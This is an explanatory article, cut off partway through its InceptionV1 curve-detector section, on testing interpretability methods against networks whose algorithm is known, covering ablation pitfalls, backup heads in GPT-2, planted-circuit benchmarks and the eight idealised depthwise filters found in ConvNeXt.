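# Testing interpretability methods on networks whose algorithm is known

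## Why interpretability methods need networks with a known algorithm

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Engineers choose this layout, but a training procedure adjusts the weights, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs are right on many examples. The trained network therefore runs an algorithm that nobody wrote, and a person can learn almost nothing about it by looking at the raw weights.

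Interpretability research tries to find out what algorithm a trained network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by nearly thirty researchers, divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: split it into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposal. Most of the difficulty is in the testing.

### What a method claims, and how researchers test it

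A component may be a single neuron or something larger. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is usually an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is the part of that graph responsible for one behaviour. A typical claim might be that a few of a model's 144 attention heads produce some behaviour, and that one of them performs a particular step of it. Researchers test such causal claims by interfering with the network.

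The bluntest way to interfere is ablation. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and observes how the output changes. The choice of replacement matters. The component may never output zero in normal use, so the network may misbehave simply because the value is abnormal. Averages can have the same problem. If a component's activations all lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no real input would put it.

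An interchange intervention is more precise. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces chosen activations with their values from a different input. For example, the network might process "The capital city of France is" while one component is given the activation it would have if the sentence were about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the sentence is about.

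To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the output with that of the full network. The closer the two outputs are, the more faithful the circuit is. Rai and colleagues list two further criteria: minimality (the circuit contains nothing unnecessary) and completeness (it includes everything the network uses).

All these tests measure effects, and the same effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from songbird research. When experimenters briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, which suggests that the region is essential. But when they permanently destroy the same region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers, which suggests that the bird can do without it. The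 sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself contributes.

An ordinary trained network has no design document against which to check an interpretation. Rai and colleagues note that researchers describing what a component represents must rely on proxy measures of faithfulness because they lack the true answer. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the field also lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues cite convincing interpretations that later proved false, and cases in which different approaches to the same phenomenon produced different explanations. They also criticize researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

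### Two units that do the same job

Even a very small network shows how a sound experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion. Its input x is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, so a = x and b = x. The output is y = min(1, a + b), which is 1 when at least one unit is 1.

| Input | Intervention | a | b | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
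| 1 | set B to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | give A its value from input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating A or B alone does not change the output, so a method that ablates one unit at a time scores both as irrelevant. The measurements are correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the output depends only on these two units. A reader who knows the formula can see the mistake immediately, but one who has only the scores has no reason to suspect it.

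Faithfulness does not help here. A circuit that consists of A alone reproduces the output perfectly when B is ablated, and a circuit of B alone does equally well, so two different explanations get full marks and each omits half the mechanism. (That several explanations may fit equally well is a difficulty in its own right.)

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither throw caused the bottle to break. Ablating one component at a time relies on this same definition of a cause.

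There are too many combinations of components to fix this by ablating them all. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples, and more than 10<sup>43</sup> subsets. The table's last row shows a remedy that needs fewer tests. It starts from the input 0, where the output is 0, and inserts a single activation from the other run. Inserting either A or B alone switches the output on.

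That trick can also miss parts of a circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the arrangement above an OR gate and compare it with an AND gate, where the output needs both units. They prove that removing activations from a normal run recovers AND gates completely but OR gates only in part or not at all, and that inserting activations into a corrupted run does the reverse. They therefore recommend doing both. To check the theory, they built a one-layer transformer with the gates designed in and tested the main types of search method on it. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from a gradient, meaning the slope of the output, found none of an OR gate's connections. This is because, as in the toy network, a small change in either unit doesn't change y when both are at 1, so the slope is zero. A search that removes connections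 one after another without restoring them does somewhat better, because once A is gone, removing B would change the output, so the search keeps B.

Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated such perfectly simultaneous duplicates in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so ablation can detect each one. But Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and identified a group of attention heads, called name movers, that write the correct name to the output. When they ablated all of these heads at once, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had compensated for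 the loss, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated this measurement in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main heads shifted the model's margin for the correct name, initially 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Ablating a main head usually still reveals part of its effect, because backups tend to compensate incompletely (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In one study, backups restored about 70 percent of what the ablation had removed, leaving about 30 percent visible. The backups themselves are harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone,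 so no score computed from those quantities in the intact model can tell them apart.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Testing such methods on a system that people already understand has a well-known precedent in neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 mapped transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, while it started up three video games. They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

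The researchers disabled the chip's transistors one by one. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and 186 stopped exactly one. Those 186 perform elementary operations such as addition and have no special tie to any game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the influence in the opposite direction. A technique that reduces all the activity to six patterns did detect the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory.

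These results did not add up to what an engineering student learns about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using adders made of logic gates made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were right only because they could check them against the processor's design. They concluded that neuroscientists should test their methods on complex artificial systems of this kind before trusting those methods on brains.

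### Planting an algorithm and recovering one

Interpretability researchers can get a network with a known algorithm either by building the algorithm into the network or by working out the algorithm that an already trained network uses.

Researchers plant an algorithm in a network by writing it down and then making the network carry it out. They may set the weights directly, as a compiler from programs to transformer weights does, or train the network under a constraint. In interchange intervention training, for example, the network is penalised whenever an interchange intervention changes its output in a way that the intended algorithm would not. Sharkey and colleagues describe both techniques as ways to build benchmarks, and say that an interpretability benchmark should, among other things, allow comparison with ground-truth explanations. They argue that validation currently takes so much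 time and thought that researchers often do too little of it. A shared set of networks with known answers would let researchers test whole methods, rather than mostly defending one explanation at a time as they do now.

If a method misses one side of an OR gate that was planted in a network, the method has clearly failed. Success is weaker evidence, because the network may be easy to interpret in ways that natural networks are not. A tidy program translated directly into weights has one path for each step and no extra structure. Training tends to produce redundancy, and often superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The networks in *InterpBench* (2024) narrow the gap, since they contain a planted circuit but their weights resemble those of ordinary trained models. Even so, a benchmark tests only the difficulties its designers thought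 of. A planted circuit with a single path for each step would never have exposed the mistake about units A and B. Mueller therefore asks for toy models with redundant and backup causes built in. Sharkey and colleagues worry more broadly that a field focused on small toy models may reward methods that do not carry over to the systems whose safety is in question.

Researchers can avoid the objection that a test network is artificial by using one trained in the ordinary way. They study it until they believe they know its algorithm, then check other methods against this recovered mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues compare such heavily studied networks to fruit flies and mice in biology, where laboratories can check their results against decades of earlier work. They add that the field has not agreed on which networks to use, though GPT-2 and a small transformer that does modular addition are common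 choices.

The weakness is that the answer key is itself somebody's interpretation, as with GPT-2's backup heads. Gong and colleagues propose a method that ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.941 at identifying the backups, against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. But the correct answers come from Wang and colleagues, who removed the main heads and picked the eight heads that then had the largest direct influence on the output. The method and the answer key come from much the same experiment, so part of the agreement was to be expected. Gong and colleagues also have evidence that depends less on the labels. When they remove the main heads and hold the heads their method selected at their normal outputs, so that these cannot respond to the removal, the model's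 performance drops sharply.

Then there is the question of what those heads are doing. "Backup" suggests a part that lies idle until another part fails, and Gong and colleagues call the heads dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They vary the strength λ of the main signal gradually, where an ordinary ablation makes a single jump. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it points to the opposite answer. If a component switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. What they find is close to a straight line,

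E(λ) = own + γλ,

in which "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the main signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A negative γ makes the component a counterweight. It pulls against the main signal all the time, in the intact model too, and ablation merely takes away what it was pulling against. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach follow this line, and all seven are counterweights.

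If Ahmad and colleagues are right about those seven, the list of heads from 2022 can stand, but the account of what the heads do has to change. An answer key of this sort would then be safer for testing methods that locate a mechanism than for testing methods that explain how it works. Ahmad and colleagues write that their own findings, which also come from an intervention, are open to the same scrutiny.

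## Scale-space and steerable filters in ConvNeXt

For GPT-2's name circuit, the answer key was an earlier interpretation of the same network. Researchers who study image networks can use an answer key from outside the network. Before neural networks took over computer vision, engineers spent decades designing image filters by hand, and they fully worked out the mathematics of those filters. If a trained network contains the same filters, researchers can describe that part of it using mathematics developed independently of the network.

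ConvNeXt, a family of image classifiers from 2022, appears to contain scale-space and steerable filters. Most of its small filters look like the blurs and edge detectors of classical vision, which makes ConvNeXt a candidate for a recovered mechanism. But filters are only part of an algorithm, and quite different algorithms can use the same ones.

### Convolution, blur and scale

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. Convolution places the filter over every position in the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness under it and adds the products. The sums form a new image, called the filter's response. For example, the two-weight filter (−1, +1) turns a row of pixels with the values 3, 5 and 9 into 2 and 4, the increase from each pixel to the next. On a row of equal pixels it gives zero. This is a difference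 filter, the discrete counterpart of a derivative. A filter whose weights are all positive and add up to 1 takes a local average, which blurs the image.

The standard blur uses Gaussian weights,

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ²,

which are largest at the centre and fall off equally in every direction. The number σ, called the scale, sets the width of the blur. Two blurs in a row amount to one wider blur whose σ² is the sum of the two, so blurs of scale 3 and 4 combine into one of scale 5.

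A photograph shows different structures at different scales, such as leaves at a fine scale and the whole tree at a coarser one. Scale-space theory, which goes back to work by Iijima in 1962 and Koenderink in 1984, therefore represents an image as a family of increasingly blurred copies. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) recount in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* how the theory derives the Gaussian and its derivatives from requirements on the blur, such as treating all directions alike and not creating structure at a coarse scale that was absent at a finer one. This argument applies to the first layer of a vision system, so it gave no reason to expect such filters deep inside a trained network.

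As the scale grows, brightness spreads through the image the way heat spreads through a metal plate. If L is the blurred image and s = σ²,

∂L/∂s = ½ (L<sub>xx</sub> + L<sub>yy</sub>).

The bracket is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. Subtracting a slightly wider blur from a narrower one therefore has nearly the same effect as applying a negative Laplacian. The combined filter, called a difference of Gaussians, has a positive centre and a negative surround, and it picks out blobs.

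Storing every blurred copy at full size is wasteful, because a blurred image has little fine detail. Peter Burt and Edward Adelson's image pyramid, published in 1983, blurs the image, discards every second row and column, and repeats. Each level has a quarter of the pixels of the one before, so the whole stack takes a third more space than the original. The blur has to come first, because discarding rows and columns from a sharp image turns fine stripes into false coarse ones. Burt and Adelson also subtracted an enlarged copy of the next coarser level from each level. This leaves detail of one size at each level, and the original image can still be rebuilt from the levels.

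### Edges at any angle

Differences between neighbouring pixels pick up noise as well as edges, so it helps to blur first. Blurring and then differentiating gives the same result as a single convolution with the derivative of the Gaussian,

g<sub>x</sub> = −(x/σ²) g,

which has a positive and a negative lobe side by side. It responds where brightness changes from left to right. Its counterpart g<sub>y</sub> responds to vertical changes.

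A Gabor filter puts a wave under the Gaussian envelope. In the form that Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) use in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, its real part is

exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ),

where u and v are the pixel's coordinates after a rotation to the filter's own angle. The wavelength λ sets the width of the stripes and γ the length of the filter, while ψ determines whether a stripe or an edge lies at the centre. When the envelope leaves room for only one bright and one dark stripe, a Gabor filter looks much like a Gaussian derivative, and which name a researcher gives to a learned filter is then partly a matter of taste.

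Neural network researchers know Gabor filters well because training produces them. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, and many of them look like Gabor filters. The response patterns of many cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys also look like Gabor filters. Malhotra and colleagues point out that other filters in that AlexNet layer are unlike anything neuroscientists have observed in the visual cortex of these animals.

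To find edges at every angle, one could run a separate filter for each angle. William Freeman and Edward Adelson showed in 1991 that for some filters a few fixed angles are enough, and they called these filters steerable. The first derivative of a Gaussian is the simplest case. Let φ be the direction in which the brightness changes. Measured along that direction, a pixel lies at a distance u = x cos φ + y sin φ from the centre. The Gaussian itself is round, so rotating it changes nothing, and the rotated derivative filter simply has u in place of x:

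g<sub>φ</sub> = −(u/σ²) g = cos φ · g<sub>x</sub> + sin φ · g<sub>y</sub>.

Because convolution only multiplies and adds, the same weights apply to the responses:

R<sub>φ</sub> = cos φ · R<sub>x</sub> + sin φ · R<sub>y</sub>.

At 30 degrees the cosine is 0.866 and the sine is 0.5, so the response is 0.866 of the horizontal response plus 0.5 of the vertical one. If the horizontal response at some pixel is 4 and the vertical response is 2, a filter at 30 degrees would give 3.464 + 1 = 4.464, and nobody has to build that filter to find out. The response is largest near 27 degrees, where it reaches √(4² + 2²) = 4.472. Second derivatives need three fixed filters, because their rule includes a mixed term:

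R<sub>φφ</sub> = cos²φ · R<sub>xx</sub> + 2 cos φ sin φ · R<sub>xy</sub> + sin²φ · R<sub>yy</sub>.

### Where ConvNeXt does its filtering

Inside a network, the output of each layer is a stack of images called channels. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel has a separate filter for every input channel, so spatial patterns and the mixing of channels are entangled in one large block of weights. ConvNeXt splits the work into two steps. The depthwise step applies one filter of 7 × 7 weights to each channel and keeps the channels apart. The pointwise step forms weighted sums of the channels at each pixel and ignores the neighbouring pixels. With the depthwise filters written as K, the input channels as X and the mixing weights as W, an output channel is

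Z = W<sub>1</sub>(K<sub>1</sub> ∗ X<sub>1</sub>) + W<sub>2</sub>(K<sub>2</sub> ∗ X<sub>2</sub>) + … ,

where ∗ stands for convolution. For 96 channels in and 96 out, an ordinary layer needs 451,584 weights and the split version 13,920.

A ConvNeXt V2 block applies its depthwise filters, normalises the channels at each pixel, and runs two pointwise steps with a nonlinear function and another normalisation between them. It then adds the result to its input. All spatial filtering within the block therefore happens in the depthwise filters, where researchers can inspect it directly. The Tiny model has 18 such blocks, with 6,624 depthwise filters in total. The filters contain 324,576 weights, a little over 1 percent of the model's 28 million.

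### From a million filters to eight

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected depthwise filters from many trained networks, more than a million for each of two filter sizes. They left out each network's first layer, whose Gabor-like filters were already familiar. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each remaining filter to a single number between 0 and 1. They then decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers back into filters and labelled segments of the resulting spectrum by hand. The main types were a centre that contrasts with its surround, the first and second derivatives of that pattern, and a cross. Ordinary convolutional networks showed no such order beyond their early layers.

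The researchers counted a filter as classified if its cosine dissimilarity to some decoded shape was below 0.3. By this test, they could classify 97.33 percent of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, but only 56.64 percent of those in ConvMixer, another network with depthwise filters. The threshold is fairly generous, so a filter can belong to a cluster without being a near copy of the template. If dissimilarity means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, a filter at the limit has a correlation of 0.7 with its template, which accounts for 49 percent of the filter's variation. Random noise on a 7 × 7 grid would hardly ever come that close, so chance doesn't explain the clusters.

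In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, the same group (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues) then proposed that depthwise filters tend towards a common set, whatever the data, task or architecture. To test this, they divided ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, into natural and man-made things. They trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made part, then froze its depthwise filters and moved them into a new network, which they trained on the natural part. The new network classified 86.9 percent of test images correctly, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. When they shuffled the transferred filters across layers, accuracy fell only to 86.2 percent.

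How small could the common set be? Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, started from 50 candidate shapes, decoded from evenly spaced numbers as before. They replaced every depthwise filter f in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny by its closest approximation of the form

a f′ + b,

where f′ is one of the candidates, a rescales it and b adds a constant to all its weights. Then they removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal cost the least accuracy. Accuracy held fairly steady until about ten candidates remained and dropped sharply below eight. A second search, among close variants of the best ten, produced the final eight.

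With these eight shapes and no retraining, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny still classified 76.7 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly, down from 83.0 percent. With eight random filters instead, it classified 0.10 percent correctly, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The eight shapes also worked in HorNet Tiny, which has a different design and was not used in the search. Its accuracy fell from 82.3 to 76.0 percent.

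### The eight filters as smoothed differences

Lindeberg and colleagues modelled each of the eight as a simple operation on a Gaussian blur.

| Filter | Idealised form | Filters of this type in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | blur, then one-sided vertical difference | 375 |
| 2 and 4 | blur, then one-sided horizontal difference | 299 |
| 5 | blur, then centred horizontal difference | 154 |
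| 6 | blur, then centred vertical difference | 705 |
| 7 | sharpening: the image minus a multiple of its blurred Laplacian | 915 |
| 8 | blur alone | 4,176 |

A one-sided difference compares a pixel with one neighbour, and a centred difference is half the difference between the neighbours on either side. In the row 3, 5, 9, the one-sided differences at the middle pixel are 2 and 4, and the centred difference is their average, 3. The second difference is 4 − 2 = 2. Combining the one-sided filters can therefore give second derivatives along the two axes, even though none of the eight filters is a second derivative in one direction.

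Some of the measurements fit this account closely. In theory, the absolute weights of a horizontal Gaussian derivative have twice as much variance horizontally as vertically, and for Filter 5 the variances are 3.85 and 1.85. The one-sided filters fit less well. Their weights are centred 0.56 to 0.69 pixels from the middle, whereas those of a pure one-sided difference would be centred 0.5 pixels away. Filter 2, nominally horizontal, responds to vertical change 29 percent as strongly as to horizontal change.

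The matching also ignores a filter's overall strength and base level, which Lindeberg and colleagues regard as inessential because later weights and bias terms can compensate for them. This is true of the strength but not of the base level. Adding a constant to all 49 weights contributes a multiple of the average brightness in the 7 × 7 window, which varies across the image, whereas a bias term is the same everywhere. For example, a blur whose weights add up to 1 leaves flat regions unchanged. If 1/49 is subtracted from each weight, the filter gives zero in those regions and responds only to spots that differ from their surroundings. Both filters would count as Filter 8, the type that covers 63 percent of the model, so "blur" describes the shape of those filters better than it describes their effect.

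To complete the models, the researchers had to find the scale of each blur, and they tried four methods. Method A finds the σ at which a continuous Gaussian derivative has the same variance as the learned filter's weights. Method B does the same with a version of the Gaussian designed for pixel grids. Both give the central pixels more influence, because stray weights near the edge would otherwise inflate the variance. Method C chooses the σ that minimises the absolute differences between the model's weights and the learned ones, and Method D minimises the squared differences. Methods C and D each have a version with separate horizontal and vertical scales (C1 and D1) and one with a single scale (C2 and D2).

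| | Method A | Method B | Method C1 | Method D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 4: horizontal and vertical scale | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.46 | 0.56, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.00 |
| Filter 5: horizontal and vertical scale | 1.08, 0.80 | 1.11, 0.95 | 1.31, 0.88 | 1.30, 1.00 |
| Filter 8: horizontal and vertical scale | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.59 | 0.62, 0.61 |
| Accuracy with all eight swapped in | 63.96% | 65.70% | 62.70% | 62.33% |

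If a learned filter had exactly the model's shape, Methods B, C and D would give the same scale, and A would differ only because it treats the pixel grid as continuous. The methods nearly agree for Filter 8. Filter 4 has the assumed shape only approximately, so the result depends on which errors a method penalises most. Variance gives more importance to weights far from the centre, while squared error depends mainly on the few largest discrepancies. For the vertical scale of Filter 4, Method B gives a slight blur and Method D1 gives none.

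A closer match to the weights does not guarantee better performance either. Method D1 allows any pair of scales, including the equal pairs that D2 is limited to, so its squared error can never be larger than D2's. But the network did worse with D1's filters (62.33 percent) than with D2's (63.80 percent).

All the fitted blurs are slight. With Method B's scales, Filter 8 has about half of its total weight on the central pixel.

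### Swapping filters in and training around them

Method B's filters did best in the trained network, but their accuracy of 65.70 percent was 17 points below the original's 82.79 percent. Lindeberg and colleagues then froze Method B's filters in a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny and trained the rest of the network for 300 passes through ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 82.54 percent over three runs.

| Depthwise filters | Swapped into a trained network | Frozen while the rest trains |
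|---|---|---|
| Eight learned shapes | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised shapes (Method B) | 65.70% | 82.54% |
| Eight random filters | 0.10% | no result |

The swap tests how well the eight shapes describe one particular network. Every other weight keeps the value it had when the network used its own filters, so errors in the description reduce accuracy. By this measure the idealised filters are a rough description, since the network misclassifies 34 percent of images with them and 17 percent with its own.

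Training around frozen filters shows whether a good classifier can be built on them. The pointwise weights can change during training to make up for much of what the filters lack. Going from learned shapes to idealised ones lowers accuracy by 11 points in the swap but only 0.15 points after training.

Other networks can compensate for far worse filters. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze spatial filters at their random starting values and trained everything else. Most of the networks they tried on ImageNet lost 3.2 to 8.2 points of accuracy, including MobileNets, which also use depthwise filters. ResNet-18 lost 35 points because it has no pointwise steps that could recombine the random filters into useful ones. In a small network with many added pointwise combinations, random filters scored slightly higher than learned ones on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs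 (91.89 against 91.60 percent).

Using the eight shapes in ConvNeXt lowers its accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so they are probably better than random filters. Gavrikov and Keuper also find that learning the filters matters more as filters get larger, and ConvNeXt's are large. But their networks differ too much from ConvNeXt for a direct comparison. Neither paper on the eight filters includes the needed control, a ConvNeXt trained around frozen random filters, in its ImageNet comparison.

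The frozen-filter network also began with information from trained networks, although Lindeberg and colleagues describe it as trained from scratch. To decide which of the eight shapes each channel would get, they matched each filter in a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the nearest idealised shape and copied that assignment. The other weights came from a model already trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The 82.54 percent result therefore shows that eight shapes suffice when a trained network has determined their arrangement. The earlier shuffling experiment suggests that the arrangement may not matter much, but randomly assigning the eight shapes would test this directly.

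In a further run, Lindeberg and colleagues also let training adjust the scales. Accuracy was practically the same, at 82.61 percent, but the scales changed considerably. The horizontal scale of Filter 5 averaged 0.63 after training, compared with the 1.11 fitted with Method B. They conclude that the shapes matter more than their exact parameters. Accuracy after training is therefore of little use for deciding which fitted scale is right.

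### From matching filters to a matching algorithm

Lindeberg and colleagues raise the possibility that ConvNeXt steers its horizontal and vertical derivative filters to find edges at other angles, but they qualify it because each channel has only one filter. Steering combines a horizontal and a vertical response to the same image, whereas ConvNeXt's pointwise step adds the horizontal response of one channel to the vertical response of another. The sum is the response of a rotated filter only if the two channels carry the same content. They therefore say that their interpretation applies to the population of filters as a whole and not to individual ones.

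To show that the network steers its filters, one would need to find pairs of channels with the same content and scale, and pointwise weights in the ratio cos φ to sin φ. This means following weights from one layer to the next, as researchers did for the curve detectors in the InceptionV1 network. An interchange intervention could then test whether changing the two responses together has the same effect as rotating an edge in the image.

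Most of the algorithm has to be in the pointwise weights, if only because the depthwise filters are so similar across networks. A network learning to recognise breeds of cats and dogs does better with filters taken from a network trained to recognise food than with filters trained on its own data. So the filters cannot contain much of what distinguishes the two tasks. The more similar filters are across networks, the less we can learn from them about what a particular network computes. The scattering transform, which is designed by hand, also starts from wave-like filters, but its definition includes every later step.

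When Babaiee and colleagues transferred the pointwise layers and froze them, accuracy dropped. But accuracy also dropped when a network received its own earlier pointwise weights and had to relearn only the rest; on food photographs, it fell from 87.6 to 63.6 percent. The first drop is therefore not proof that the pointwise layers hold the task-specific knowledge. The researchers suspect that frozen pointwise layers make training difficult, and draw no conclusion about what those layers contain.

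Even the list of basic filters is partly a choice. Two one-sided differences can be computed from a centred first difference and a second difference, and vice versa, so a network that can combine responses freely could start from either pair. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes networks with a different fixed set, made of five patterns and their negatives, which the pointwise layers learn to mix.

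Similar filters can also arise for reasons that have little to do with the task. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct patches of natural photographs from as few active elements as possible. The model's elements came to resemble Gabor filters, even though it had no labels and wasn't trained to recognise anything. A classifier may have similar filters in its first layer only because it was trained on photographs with similar statistics.

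Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested this more directly. They measured how strongly a network's first layer responds to fine, medium and coarse patterns, and found nearly the same profile across different starting weights and datasets. Then they trained networks on images with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. The profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of networks trained on the true labels. Deep networks trained on true labels with random, frozen filters in the first layer performed almost as well as usual.

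For a simplified network without nonlinear functions, Chowers and Weiss derived the profile mathematically. Up to a constant, and apart from a small random term, the first layer's sensitivity to pattern i after t training steps is

e<sub>i</sub> = |1 − (1 − ηλ<sub>i</sub>²)<sup>t</sup>| / λ<sub>i</sub>,

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the pattern in the training images and η is the size of each step. The labels do not appear in the formula. It rests on the assumption that no single pattern correlates with them, which Chowers and Weiss found to be nearly true of real datasets. With long training the sensitivity approaches 1/λ<sub>i</sub>, so the layer turns down whatever is common in the images and turns up whatever is rare. The formula also fits the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks well. This evidence concerns only the first layer, and the profile is a coarser description than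 the exact shape of a filter. It is enough to show that a regularity in learned filters can come from the images and the training procedure alone.

Training can completely change how a network classifies images without any change in its design. Malhotra and colleagues took networks that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and trained them further on CIFAR-10 images, each with one added pixel whose position and colour depended on the class. The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the accuracy of one of them, VGG-16, fell almost to chance on images without the pixel. In another experiment, the researchers first trained VGG-16 to nearly 90 percent accuracy on the ordinary images, then trained it on images with the pixel. When they then gave each image the pixel of a different class, accuracy was zero because the network was now classifying by the pixel alone.

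Filters have some influence on which rule a network learns. When Malhotra and colleagues replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters, which remove much of the finest detail, the network relied far less on the pixel, but its accuracy on normal images fell from about 95 to about 70 percent. The researchers add that a larger misleading feature would pass through the filters, and the network would use that instead.

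Like an image pyramid, ConvNeXt processes images at several scales, but its architecture guarantees this even before training. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, its four stages work on grids 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels wide, so a blur of 0.6 grid steps covers 2.4 pixels of the original image in the first stage and 19 in the last. Finding processing at several scales would therefore be less informative than finding something the architecture leaves open. For instance, Burt and Adelson's method must blur the image before discarding pixels, whereas ConvNeXt may or may not learn to do so.

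## Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and their hand-built copy

The work on ConvNeXt identified the network's filters but did not show how the network combines them. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues at OpenAI had already worked this out for a small part of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. They traced its weights through five layers to ten neurons that respond to curves, then built a network by hand that does much the same job. Researchers have since tested newer methods by checking their results against what is known about these curve detectors.

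The ten curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1's fifth layer, called 3b. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each has its own preferred orientation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each of these neurons at every position in the image.

### What the ten neurons respond to

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses, and three their connections.

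One argument comes from feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise one neuron's activation as far as possible. For the curve detectors, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. This is causal evidence, because everything in the final image is there to raise the activation. But these images push activation to an extreme, and a neuron could respond to something quite different at ordinary levels.

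To study those levels, the researchers concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379. Its activation is above zero in only 11 percent of cases across ImageNet, and strong responses are rare, so the team drew the same number of images from each band of activation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them, into four groups: curves at the neuron's preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. The images with the strongest responses were reliably curves, but many with weak responses had no curve that Cammarata could see.

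A neuron that usually fires weakly may still have most of its influence through its few strong responses. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level a by its probability p(a) and looked at the contributions to the expected activation,

E = Σ a · p(a).

For example, if a neuron's activation were 10 in a tenth of all cases and 500 in a hundredth, the weak responses would contribute 1 to its average activation and the strong ones 5. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55 percent of the average.

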